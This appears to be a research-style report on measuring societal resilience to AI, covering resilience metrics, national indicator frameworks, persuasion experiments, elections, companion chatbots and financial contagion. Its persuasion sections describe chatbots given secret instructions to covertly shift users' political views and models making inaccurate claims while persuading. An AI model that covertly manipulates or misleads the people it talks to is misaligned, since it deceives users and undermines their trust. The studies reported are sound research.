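Suppose service A falls by 20% and recovers steadily over 10 days, while service B falls by 40% and recovers steadily over 4 days. Both areas are triangles, so

loss for A = ½ × 20 × 10 = 100 percentage-point days;

loss for B = ½ × 40 × 4 = 80 percentage-point days.

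A is more robust, because it never drops below 80%. B loses less in total, because it recovers faster.

Which is better depends on the acceptable level. If these are water supplies, and hospitals have to turn patients away when the supply drops below 70%, then A never causes that problem and B causes it for the whole first day. If they are passport offices, most people can wait a few days, and B is probably better.

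The formula also doesn't measure how the loss is distributed. A 20% fall in the water supply could mean weaker pressure for everyone or dry taps for one district in five.

Robustness is easiest to measure where something like a meter tracks performance, as with electricity, water and card payments. Trust in the courts is much harder to assess this way. A survey could track it from week to week, but 100% trust is not obviously full performance, because people ought to trust the courts less if they find out that judges take bribes.

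### How close the edge is

Bruneau's formula assumes that the service recovers. Carpenter and colleagues are more interested in how big a shock a system can take before it stops returning to its old state, and their clearest example is a lake.

Phosphorus from fertiliser and manure washes off farms into the lake. When phosphorus is low, the water near the bottom keeps its oxygen, and iron in the sediment binds the phosphorus there. When it is high, algae grow, die and sink. As they rot they use up the oxygen, and the iron releases its phosphorus, which feeds more algae. So the lake can settle into a clear state or a murky one, and each tends to sustain itself.

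In this model, the resilience of the clear state is the amount of extra phosphorus the water can take before the lake turns murky. That amount shrinks as phosphorus builds up in the sediment over the years, although the water may look as clear as ever.

The benefits office has a margin too. In a normal week the model holds 56 applications and the caseworkers can check 100, so the office can take another 44 before a queue starts to grow. If the ministry cut staff until the caseworkers could check only 60, the margin would fall to 4. Nobody would notice in a normal week, because the caseworkers would still check all 56.

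In the model, the flood then brings 550 applications a week for four weeks, after which applications return to their normal rate. With the original staff, the queue reaches 1,800 and then shrinks by 44 a week, so it takes 41 weeks to clear. With the reduced staff, it reaches 1,960 and shrinks by 4 a week, which takes 490 weeks, or more than nine years. Waiting times from before the flood would not have shown this difference.

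This calculation is easy because the office has one queue and a known number of caseworkers, but nobody has an equation for the tipping point of a political system. Even for ecosystems, Carpenter and colleagues found that researchers had mostly used resilience as a metaphor, and that some stricter definitions worked in a model but not in the field.

### Indicators for a whole country

Researchers who can't measure a country's resilience directly often use *indicators*, which are things they can count and believe are related to it. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI, to complement tests of what a model can do.

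Gandhi and colleagues give indicators for two kinds of risk. Their framework divides the indicators among vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. At the benefits office, the model's reliance on wording would be a vulnerability, reserve caseworkers would be coping capacity, and a redesigned form would be adaptive capacity.

| | What it covers | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
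|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make a society more susceptible | Share of people online; share of businesses with cyber incidents | Hospital beds; infant mortality; crowding; terrorist groups; access to weapons materials |
| Coping capacity | Resources for absorbing a shock and recovering straight afterwards | Incident response; number of security professionals; how widely people install software fixes | Emergency plans; stocks of medicines; disease surveillance; trained first responders |
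| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term work to plan for risks and reduce them | Training of future specialists; security standards; software designed to be secure | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; protection of the health system; public preparedness |

National income, state competence, and democracy and peace count as vulnerability indicators for both risks. Adaptive capacity also includes changes that permanently reshape a system, such as using AI tools to find and fix software flaws on a large scale.

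The capacities overlap. A shortage of hospital beds is a background condition, but a country also uses beds to cope with an attack. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society did nothing, which would have separated it more cleanly from the ability to cope. They decided that this would be too hard to measure.

A bigger limitation is that the framework does not yet cover political or economic harm. It has no indicators for manipulated elections, lost jobs or a benefits system that stops paying. It includes democracy only as a condition that affects how well a country withstands attacks, although AI might also damage democracy. The two risks it covers are close to the ones Lutnick assigned to CAISI, so for now it fits the national-security sense of AI security better than the broad one.

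Gandhi and colleagues suggest that later versions also cover over-reliance on AI, the loss of skills that may follow, and AI failures in financial markets. They also considered loss of control over AI, but thought the definitions were not yet good enough.

### Australia, without a score

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data. Some of the results seem to point in opposite directions:

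- Australia has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their readiness for epidemics, puts its health system capacity fifth in the world.
- The International Telecommunication Union puts Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity. But only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024.
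- About 30% of businesses with ten or more employees had a cyber incident, compared with an OECD average of just under 20%. That could mean weak defences, or it could mean that Australian firms are better at noticing attacks.

Some of the indicators are weak. Gandhi and colleagues estimated the number of cybersecurity professionals from the number of Australian developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Australia has 1.8 million of these developers, the 19th-highest total in the world, but most programmers are not security specialists. Cihon worked at GitHub when he contributed to the paper. In another entry, Australia's plan for chemical and biological incidents has a B minus against a NATO standard, attributed to "CLAUDE", which apparently means that an AI model graded it.

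Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate a total score. They meant the trial to reveal practical difficulties, and the main one was the lack of a baseline. They had not defined what an adequately resilient country would look like or collected the same data for other countries. Many of their sources were rankings, which show how a country compares with others but not whether it is adequately prepared. A country ranked fifth could be badly prepared, and so could the four above it.

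A combined score also depends on how its parts are weighted. Suppose someone scores Australia's top-tier cybersecurity rating as 100 and the 15% compliance rate among its government bodies as 15. With equal weights, the average is 57.5. If compliance counts three times as much as the rating, the average is about 36, and if the rating counts three times as much, it is about 79. Gandhi and colleagues say that the relative importance of such variables is hard to determine, especially when there are few past shocks to learn from.

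The trial was more useful for finding particular gaps that a government could fix without knowing its total score. Australia did not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA before filling them, and its defence force's health command had not run a course on chemical and biological incidents since 2012.

But a list of gaps covers only the disturbances its writers considered. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike severely disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police and media, and cost more than A$1 billion. Gandhi and colleagues describe the disruption as a sign of how much Australia depends on foreign technology companies, yet none of their indicators measures that dependence directly.

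### An index meets a pandemic

Much of the health data in the Australian trial came from the Global Health Security Index. The first edition came out in October 2019, just before COVID-19, which was an unusually good test of whether indicators predict how well countries cope.

Preparedness scores did poorly in early tests. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that neither score was correlated with how fast countries detected COVID-19 or how many people died. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published tests of the Global Health Security Index found that it did not predict the size of countries' epidemics.

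The answer also depended on the date. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores on the index with COVID-19 death rates in major EU countries and the United Kingdom. The correlation coefficient *r*, which runs from −1 to 1, should be negative if better-prepared countries have fewer deaths. Early in the pandemic it was 0.52, so countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 *r* was −0.55, which would have made the index look fairly good.

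Official death counts are part of the difficulty, because a country that tests more people finds more COVID-19 deaths. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided this by counting deaths from all causes in 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. They used the trend from 2015 to 2019 to estimate how many people would have died anyway, and calculated

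excess mortality ratio = (observed deaths − expected deaths) ÷ expected deaths.

A country that expected 100,000 deaths and had 110,000 would have a ratio of 0.10.

Among all 59 countries, those with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when Jang and colleagues looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened, and in most years it was not statistically significant in either group. Advanced economies scored 57.9 on average and emerging ones 47.4, so the index was partly measuring wealth.

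For example, suppose all the richer countries score between 53 and 63 and have about 5% more deaths than expected, while all the poorer ones score between 42 and 52 and have about 15% more. Across all the countries, higher scores go with fewer excess deaths. But a rich country that raises its score from 53 to 63 should not expect fewer deaths as a result.

Two of the index's six parts matched outcomes better. In 2021, countries that scored higher on early detection and on "risk environment", which includes effective government and social unrest, had fewer excess deaths. Jang and colleagues conclude that the index may be better at indicating a country's general capacity than at predicting deaths among similar countries.

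The study by Jang and colleagues has weaknesses too. Most of its 59 countries are relatively rich, because poorer countries often lack complete monthly records. It also used the 2021 edition of the index, so some scores may reflect what countries learned in the first year of the pandemic.

*Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* argues that there are several reasons not to judge preparedness scores by whether they predict deaths, although it accepts prediction as a common test for measures of this kind. For example, hospitals that follow infection rules should have fewer deaths after surgery. The argument has some appeal, since a government may have an excellent preparedness plan and ignore it.

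The defence has a drawback, because Gandhi and colleagues also suggest that AI developers could use their framework when deciding how strict a model's safeguards should be in different countries. If a country looks resilient to cyberattacks, a model with some hacking ability might be a lower priority there. That makes sense only if the indicators predict how much harm would follow. Nobody has yet tested the AI framework as researchers tested the health index, and it uses some of the same numbers.

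The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, wanted measurements to reflect what institutions can do under real stress, including where coordination and decisions may break down. Crisis exercises, such as the imaginary bank run that Demos helped to organise, are meant to find these weaknesses. An exercise can reveal, for example, that nobody would make a necessary telephone call, but it doesn't produce a number that officials could compare from year to year.

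### Counting a company's promises

In August 2026, Simons, Saeri and colleagues adapted the framework to companies in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, to find out whether a company that sells AI agents makes society better or worse at dealing with the agents' failures. Of their 16 indicators, those for vulnerability include how widely a company distributes its agents and whether it describes them as if they were employees. Those for coping capacity include ways to stop an agent and keep records of what it did, and those for adaptive capacity include outside testing and public incident reports.

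They tried this on Microsoft, partly because it publishes a lot about how it governs AI:

1. They collected 21 public documents that represented Microsoft's own position.
2. They searched these for 306 keywords linked to the indicators.
3. They read the matching passages and kept the 142 that really concerned an indicator.
4. They judged whether each passage was a firm commitment or just an aspiration, and whether it left the responsibility to customers.

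Microsoft did best where it also sells resilience, such as through security products and tools that give each agent a verified identity, and worse where a promise could cost it money. The documents contained little about reporting incidents, no commitment to emergency shutdowns, and no outright ban on releasing models in the highest risk category. Simons and colleagues expect a similar pattern at other companies with similar incentives, but they have studied only Microsoft.

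The fourth step was essential, because counting matches alone would have credited Microsoft with something it had not promised. "Error remediation", which is supposed to include compensating people whom an agent has harmed, had 15 matching passages, among the most of any indicator. But Microsoft generally used "remediation" as security engineers do, to mean fixing a technical problem.

The scores also depend on the reader's judgement. Simons and colleagues write that the documents did not discuss rapid intervention, yet their table lists software that detects and stops an agent's risky actions, so a second reader might have scored that indicator differently. Simons and colleagues leave it to later work to find out whether independent readers agree, and whether companies with better results have fewer or milder incidents. Until that work is done, the results describe what Microsoft says in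 public, which may overstate or understate what it does.

### Whether the precautions work

Even with a perfect measure of its resilience, a country would need to know what improves it. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to make societies resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested". They sort these efforts into those that help a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while software that detects AI-generated content is at a much earlier stage. There is little concrete evidence of how well most precautions work against AI.

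Bengio and colleagues cite some indirect evidence from research on disasters, climate and health, which suggests that such precautions reduce vulnerability and help people recover. They also describe a case from 2025 in which Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that looks for unknown software flaws, reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting one. This is good evidence that the method can work, but it doesn't show how many attacks the method would stop, and attackers can use similar tools to find flaws.

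Other evidence comes from opinion surveys. The World Economic Forum asked 409 people in 57 countries how prepared they thought their country was for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The answers may help in deciding where to look, but someone who has never been through a serious attack may be confident without good reason.

Evidence is probably lacking partly because there is little funding to gather it. The UK's AISI has offered grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in total, for projects that protect societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes AI resilience, but that total doesn't show how much will go to resilience.

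Better evidence is possible for common problems. A ministry with 40 benefits offices could choose 20 at random, give them reserve caseworkers, and then send all 40 the same surge of test applications. Within a few months it would know how much the extra caseworkers had cut waiting times. It could not run such a trial for an epidemic that someone started with the help of AI, because nobody can stage one and everyone hopes there will never be a real one to study. For the worst cases, governments will have to rely on exercises, evidence from other disasters and reports of smaller incidents. It may help that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office.

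### Recovering the wrong thing

All of this assumes that people want the system back as it was. Carpenter and colleagues point out that polluted water supplies and dictatorships can both be highly resilient. *Quantifying resilience*, a later paper on the same idea, accepts that managers may want to reduce the resilience of a bad state so that something better can replace it. Simons and colleagues make the same point about companies with the example of a tobacco company that no recession can hurt.

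Bruneau's formula can hide this, because someone has to decide what counts as 100%. Before the flood, the benefits office's first model let through 88% of honest newcomers' applications without delay. If the ministry treats that as full performance, the office has recovered completely once it gets back to 88%. If full performance means that no honest newcomer has to wait, the office still falls 12 points short every week, which adds up to 624 percentage-point weeks a year even when nothing goes wrong.

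The formula can also count a repair as damage. Suppose the office spends four weeks replacing the model with the fairer one, and during that time only 58% of honest newcomers get their money promptly. Measured against the old level of 88%, that is a loss of

30 × 4 = 120 percentage-point weeks.

The new model then lets through 97%, 9 points more than before, and after 14 weeks newcomers have gained more than they lost. But a calculation that stops when the service is back to 88% would include the loss of 120 and none of the later gains, so an official who wanted a good score would keep the old model.

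Gandhi and colleagues recognise the tension between coping, which preserves a system, and adaptation, which may have to change it. Their framework counts both, so a country could earn credit for defending an arrangement and for replacing it. They also want the communities that AI would affect to help decide which risks to include. At the benefits office, applicants would also need a say in what counts as full performance. Settled residents might object to the fairer model, because 97% of them would get their money promptly instead of 98%. If nobody asks either group, the ministry will probably use last year's figures as the standard, because it already has them.

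## Measured harm to political, social and economic systems

Nobody seems to have applied a formula like Bruneau's to an election or a stock market that AI has disturbed. Researchers have measured effects on individuals, such as how much a chatbot changes someone's opinion or how often a doctor accepts a wrong suggestion from a computer. These results show harm to a system only if the effects together make an institution work worse.

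Harms to individuals don't always add up to harm to a political system. Suppose chatbots give 10,000 people the wrong date for an election, and all of them miss the vote. Each of them has been seriously wronged, but if they would have split evenly between the two candidates, the same candidate wins. If most of them support one candidate in a close race, the wrong candidate may win. An election can also fail even if everybody votes, for example if the losing side believes a fake video of officials destroying ballots and refuses to accept the result.

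### Nine minutes with a chatbot

The largest experiments on political persuasion come from AISI and several universities. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. *Science* published the study in December 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that had instructions to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation, so

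persuasive effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group.

The average effect was 9.4 points. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. When the researchers contacted some of the GPT-4o participants again a month later, 36 to 42% of the effect remained.

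Giving the models personal information about each person added only about 0.4 points to their persuasive effect, although many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting such information. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Using a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, which matched an older version of GPT-4o. A company therefore can't keep persuasive AI away from everyone else by guarding its best model.

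Models were most persuasive when they gave many facts, or claims that looked like facts. Those told to focus on information shifted people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible.

Accuracy suffered. The researchers checked 466,769 claims with an AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals on a sample. They rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall. But for the newer GPT-4o, the figure fell from 78% to 62% when it had the instruction to use information. In the most persuasive combinations, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. That works out at roughly

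22.1 × 29.7% = 6.6 inaccurate claims in a maximally persuasive conversation;

5.6 × 16.0% = 0.9 in an average one.

The false claims were probably a by-product and not the reason people changed their minds. When one model was told to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

This suggests that AI could harm politics without changing who wins. If two parties use equally persuasive chatbots, their effects on the vote may largely cancel out, but voters will still hear their false claims. A voter who talks to both might hear 13 inaccurate claims and still vote as she had planned.

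### Debaters, canvassers and a slower machine

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), much of the same team, tested whether good human campaigners could match a chatbot. They paid people to compete with AI at changing minds on ten British policy questions. The competitors were ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the questions and spent about eight hours preparing. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

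| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

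In another test, the AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers. This is better evidence than a change on a rating scale, because people gave real money.

But participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss a subject the researchers chose. The same limitation applies to a third set of studies, conducted before the 2024 US election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the US study, talking for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

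A shift of four or nine points on a rating scale is not the same as four or nine per cent of the vote, because someone whose support for a policy rises from 30 to 39 still opposes it.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, and many people noticed. A company that wanted to influence an election would presumably try to be more subtle, and a field experiment has now tested how well subtle influence works.

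Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. The experiment went like this:

1. Participants used the service for four weeks, so that they would get used to it and trust it.
2. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot.
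3. At the end, some of the people with the ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, as in the earlier experiments.

The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views are spread). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If people had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the secret campaign would have changed about 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%.

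One reason for the difference is that people rarely talk to chatbots about politics. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to the service's news page and suggested economic topics on its home page, but by the end 40% had still seen none.

Too little exposure doesn't explain everything, though. Being in the secret group raised the share of people who received a persuasive message by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those people, then

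effect on people who received the message = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose interests gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many arguments and were no more persuaded. The messages were probably too thin. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

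The secret campaign also made users slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company could make its chatbot argue harder, but then more people would notice.

This is the best evidence so far on covert persuasion, and it suggests that the larger numbers measure what AI can do to an attentive listener. A real campaign about a well-known candidate might persuade fewer people, because the researchers chose basic income, on which few Americans have firm views, and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company might achieve a larger effect by also training the model to persuade or giving it slanted sources.

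Even a small effect could decide a close race. Suppose a million people vote and half of them use chatbots, roughly the share among American adults. If one company ran all those chatbots and changed 1% of its users' votes, 5,000 people would switch sides. A candidate's lead would change by 10,000 votes, or one percentage point. A company with a fifth of the users would change it by 0.2 points. The 1% estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from 3.7% in the intended direction to 1.6% in the opposite direction.

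### Elections in 2026

Evidence from real elections is weaker because nobody can rerun the same election without AI. Researchers can instead count how people use AI.

Americans seem to make little use of AI chatbots for politics. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,273 American adults two to three weeks before the midterm elections, in which only 8% said they had used a chatbot for information about the elections. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

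Other counts are higher. The political scientist Jonathan Nagler found that political questions made up 5 to 18% of the queries in two collections of conversations, according to Bode and Groome's *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026). The figures differ partly because "political" covers much more than elections. Nagler also found that most people wanted facts, such as the date of the election, rather than advice on how to vote. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise finds that political use is mostly practical, though its data can't show whether anyone's opinion changed.

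Chatbots can do harm by getting facts about voting wrong, even without an adversary. Bode and Groome report an audit in which the accuracy of answers about who can vote, and when, where and how, was mostly 92 to 95%. At that rate, chatbots might answer 5,000 to 8,000 of every 100,000 such questions wrongly. The answers were less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese, so the errors may affect some voters more than others. The audit did not measure how many people acted on a wrong answer, and some would have checked it or received a reminder from their local officials.

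*Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* (Vivek, 2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT and Gemini failed to reliably match voters with Hungarian parties. A voter who follows bad advice from a chatbot may vote against her own views, even though nobody set out to deceive her.

Campaigns have also started to use their own chatbots. In the midterms, some tried AI text messages to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that these chatbots may make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. The experiments suggest that these conversations could be effective, but only if voters keep replying for long enough.

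OpenAI reported in October that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, quotes a researcher who says that legitimate outlets published some of the work. When Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, tested popular chatbots, the chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections, but most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves.

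In Brazil, the fact-checking organisation Lupa counted 1,423 AI-made posts about the election between 16 August and the eve of the runoff on 25 October. More than half weren't labelled as AI-made, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026). The count doesn't measure how many voters saw the posts, believed them or changed their vote because of them.

Felix Simon, a researcher at Oxford, thinks AI influences elections much less than people suppose. He told Braun (2026), in *Por que impacto da IA em eleições pode estar sendo exagerado*, that the internet is already full of disinformation, so adding more need not have more effect. This argument is persuasive for posts, since people have limited time to read them, but less so for conversations, which used to need a human volunteer for every voter.

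A loss of trust would be harder to detect than a change in votes. Bode and Groome report that election officials regard trust as their most valuable asset and worry that AI content will erode it. Their worry is a reason to collect data on trust, but it is not a measurement of trust.

### Emotional reliance on chatbots

Social life is a system in the sense that people depend on one another for company and help, so harm could spread from individuals to a community. If someone spends her evenings with a chatbot, her friends lose her company, even if they have never used one. If enough people do this, a choir might close or an elderly neighbour might get fewer visits.

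In a survey by Pew Research Center (2026), one in ten Americans reported using chatbots for emotional support, and fewer for companionship. About a quarter used chatbots every day for some purpose, including 4% who used them almost constantly.

The best-known controlled study is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any topic the person liked. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. People who spent more time with the chatbot tended to do worse on these measures.

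The study can't establish that chatbots make people lonely. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may have chosen to talk more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks with ChatGPT made the average person lonelier than four weeks without it.

A stronger test would give half of a large group free access to a companion chatbot and ask the other half to wait six months. To measure effects on a community, researchers would have to randomise whole schools or towns, then count visits and club memberships among people who never used the chatbot. Without such studies, nobody can say whether companion chatbots weaken social life, have no effect on it or help people who already lacked company.

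### Character.AI

The harm to some individuals may have been much worse than loneliness. Character.AI ran a service where people talked to invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself after months of conversations with one of its chatbots, and other families sued later. The company barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations in November 2025. In January 2026 it and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle several of the cases.

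On 12 October 2026 Character.AI announced its bankruptcy. Futurism noted in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) that the company had once been valued at more than $1 billion. Forty-two attorneys general then objected to a sale of users' chats, TechSpot reported in November. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says that the service will keep running and that user data will move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

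These cases involved no adversary. If the families are right, a product did harm while working much as its makers intended, by holding a child's attention. The cases were settled, so no trial tested how much the chatbot contributed to each death. That is hard to establish because a suicide usually has several causes. Even if the chatbot was the main cause in every case, the lawsuits would be evidence of terrible harm to particular families, not of damage to social life as a whole.

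The bankruptcy does reveal a more systemic weakness. People had confided in a company that could fail, and when it did, creditors could sell their most private conversations. A therapist who goes bankrupt, by contrast, still has a duty of confidentiality. If a much larger chatbot company failed and switched off its service, many people would lose a source of support on the same day, and public helplines might not be able to cope.

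### Ten funds and one model

In financial markets, many firms can cause a crash by making the same sensible decision at the same time. Suppose ten funds each hold £1 billion of the same shares. Each fund uses a model to decide when to sell, and each model has a 5% chance of recommending a sale on any given day. Other investors can buy up to £3 billion of the shares in a day, so the price drops sharply if four or more funds sell their holdings on the same day.

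If the models decide independently, the chance of this on any given day is

P(4 or more of 10 sell) = 1 − P(0, 1, 2 or 3 sell) ≈ 0.1%,

or about once in four years of trading. If all ten funds use the same model, they all sell on the same days. The chance rises to 5%, which is about once a month. Each fund's own risk manager would see no difference, because her fund sells as often as before.

A fall can then feed on itself. If every 1% fall in the price leads the models to sell enough to push it down by a further *r*%, then

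total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − *r*).

If the price first falls by 5%, the total drop is 10% when *r* is 0.5 and 25% when *r* is 0.8. The more alike the models are, the more of them react to the same fall, which raises *r*.

Automated trading contributed to a market crash on 6 May 2010, long before funds could buy language models. According to a joint report by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, a fund used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to American shares. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, regardless of price. Fast automated traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Prices collapsed within minutes and began to recover after the exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds.

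That crash is good evidence that automated systems can damage a market without anyone intending it, although US prosecutors later said that a trader in London had contributed by placing fake orders, so there may have been an adversary too. But the crash was over within the hour, and the systems involved followed simple rules, so it is weaker evidence about AI that can read the news and reason about it.

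In April 2025, the Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* of the possibility that firms relying on similar AI models or data would unintentionally take similar positions and make a shock worse. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and another regulator, 75% of British financial firms already used AI, but only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a laboratory experiment on herding, with language models in place of people. Each trader gets a private hint about what an asset is worth, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy or sell. People often ignore their hint and follow the crowd. The models mostly relied on their own hints, which suggests that AI advice could make some bubbles less likely. They did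 follow the crowd when the researchers steered them towards maximising profit and following was profitable.

This experiment tests only whether models copy one another. Copies of one model can also make the same mistake independently, for example by misreading a central bank announcement in the same way. A better test would give many funds' actual models the same stressful news and see how many try to sell. A regulator could run this test because it can ask all the firms to take part, and the result would help to estimate *r*. So far, no crash has been shown to result from firms using similar AI models, though they could plausibly cause one.

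### Borrowing to build AI

In November 2026 the Bank of England warned in its Financial Stability Report that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes it more likely that stress in one place will spread. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. The Bank also thought share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures, despite recent falls.

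The risk from borrowing to invest in AI is not a harm that AI itself does to the economy, because investors could lose just as much on railways or office blocks. The borrowing becomes dangerous if AI earns less than investors hope, perhaps because few firms want it, whereas the risk from similar trading models arises when AI is so good that every firm uses it.

The two risks could still occur in the same crisis. If AI shares fell because a large borrower missed a payment, funds with similar trading models might all sell at once and deepen the fall. A regulator would then need to know about both risks, although limits on lending would reduce the first and a greater variety of trading models would reduce the second.

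### Operators who accept bad advice

People who run power grids, hospitals and water supplies are supposed to catch mistakes made by the machines that help them. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Thapa and colleagues' example of a tired grid operator relied on this tendency, but they drew on existing publications and did not measure how often operators make such mistakes. They also warn of "shadow AI", the use of unapproved tools by staff, for example to diagnose a fault. Managers can't check how much people rely on a tool they don't know about.

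The clearest measurements come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

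Suppose the suggestions are right 95% of the time. An inexperienced radiologist then classifies

0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 77%

of scans correctly, so a hospital that tracks only the average would barely notice the problem. But her mistakes now follow the machine's. If 50 hospitals use the same system and it misreads one rare kind of tumour, most of their inexperienced radiologists will probably miss it too, and a second opinion from another hospital may be no help. The human check fails in every hospital at once, much as the ten funds all sold on the same day.

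Relying on AI may also weaken the skills that operators need when they work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced it to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so part of the drop could come from differences between the patients or from heavier workloads. Still, a fall of six percentage points is large enough to worry about, since doctors who miss these growths lose the chance to remove them before they turn into cancer.

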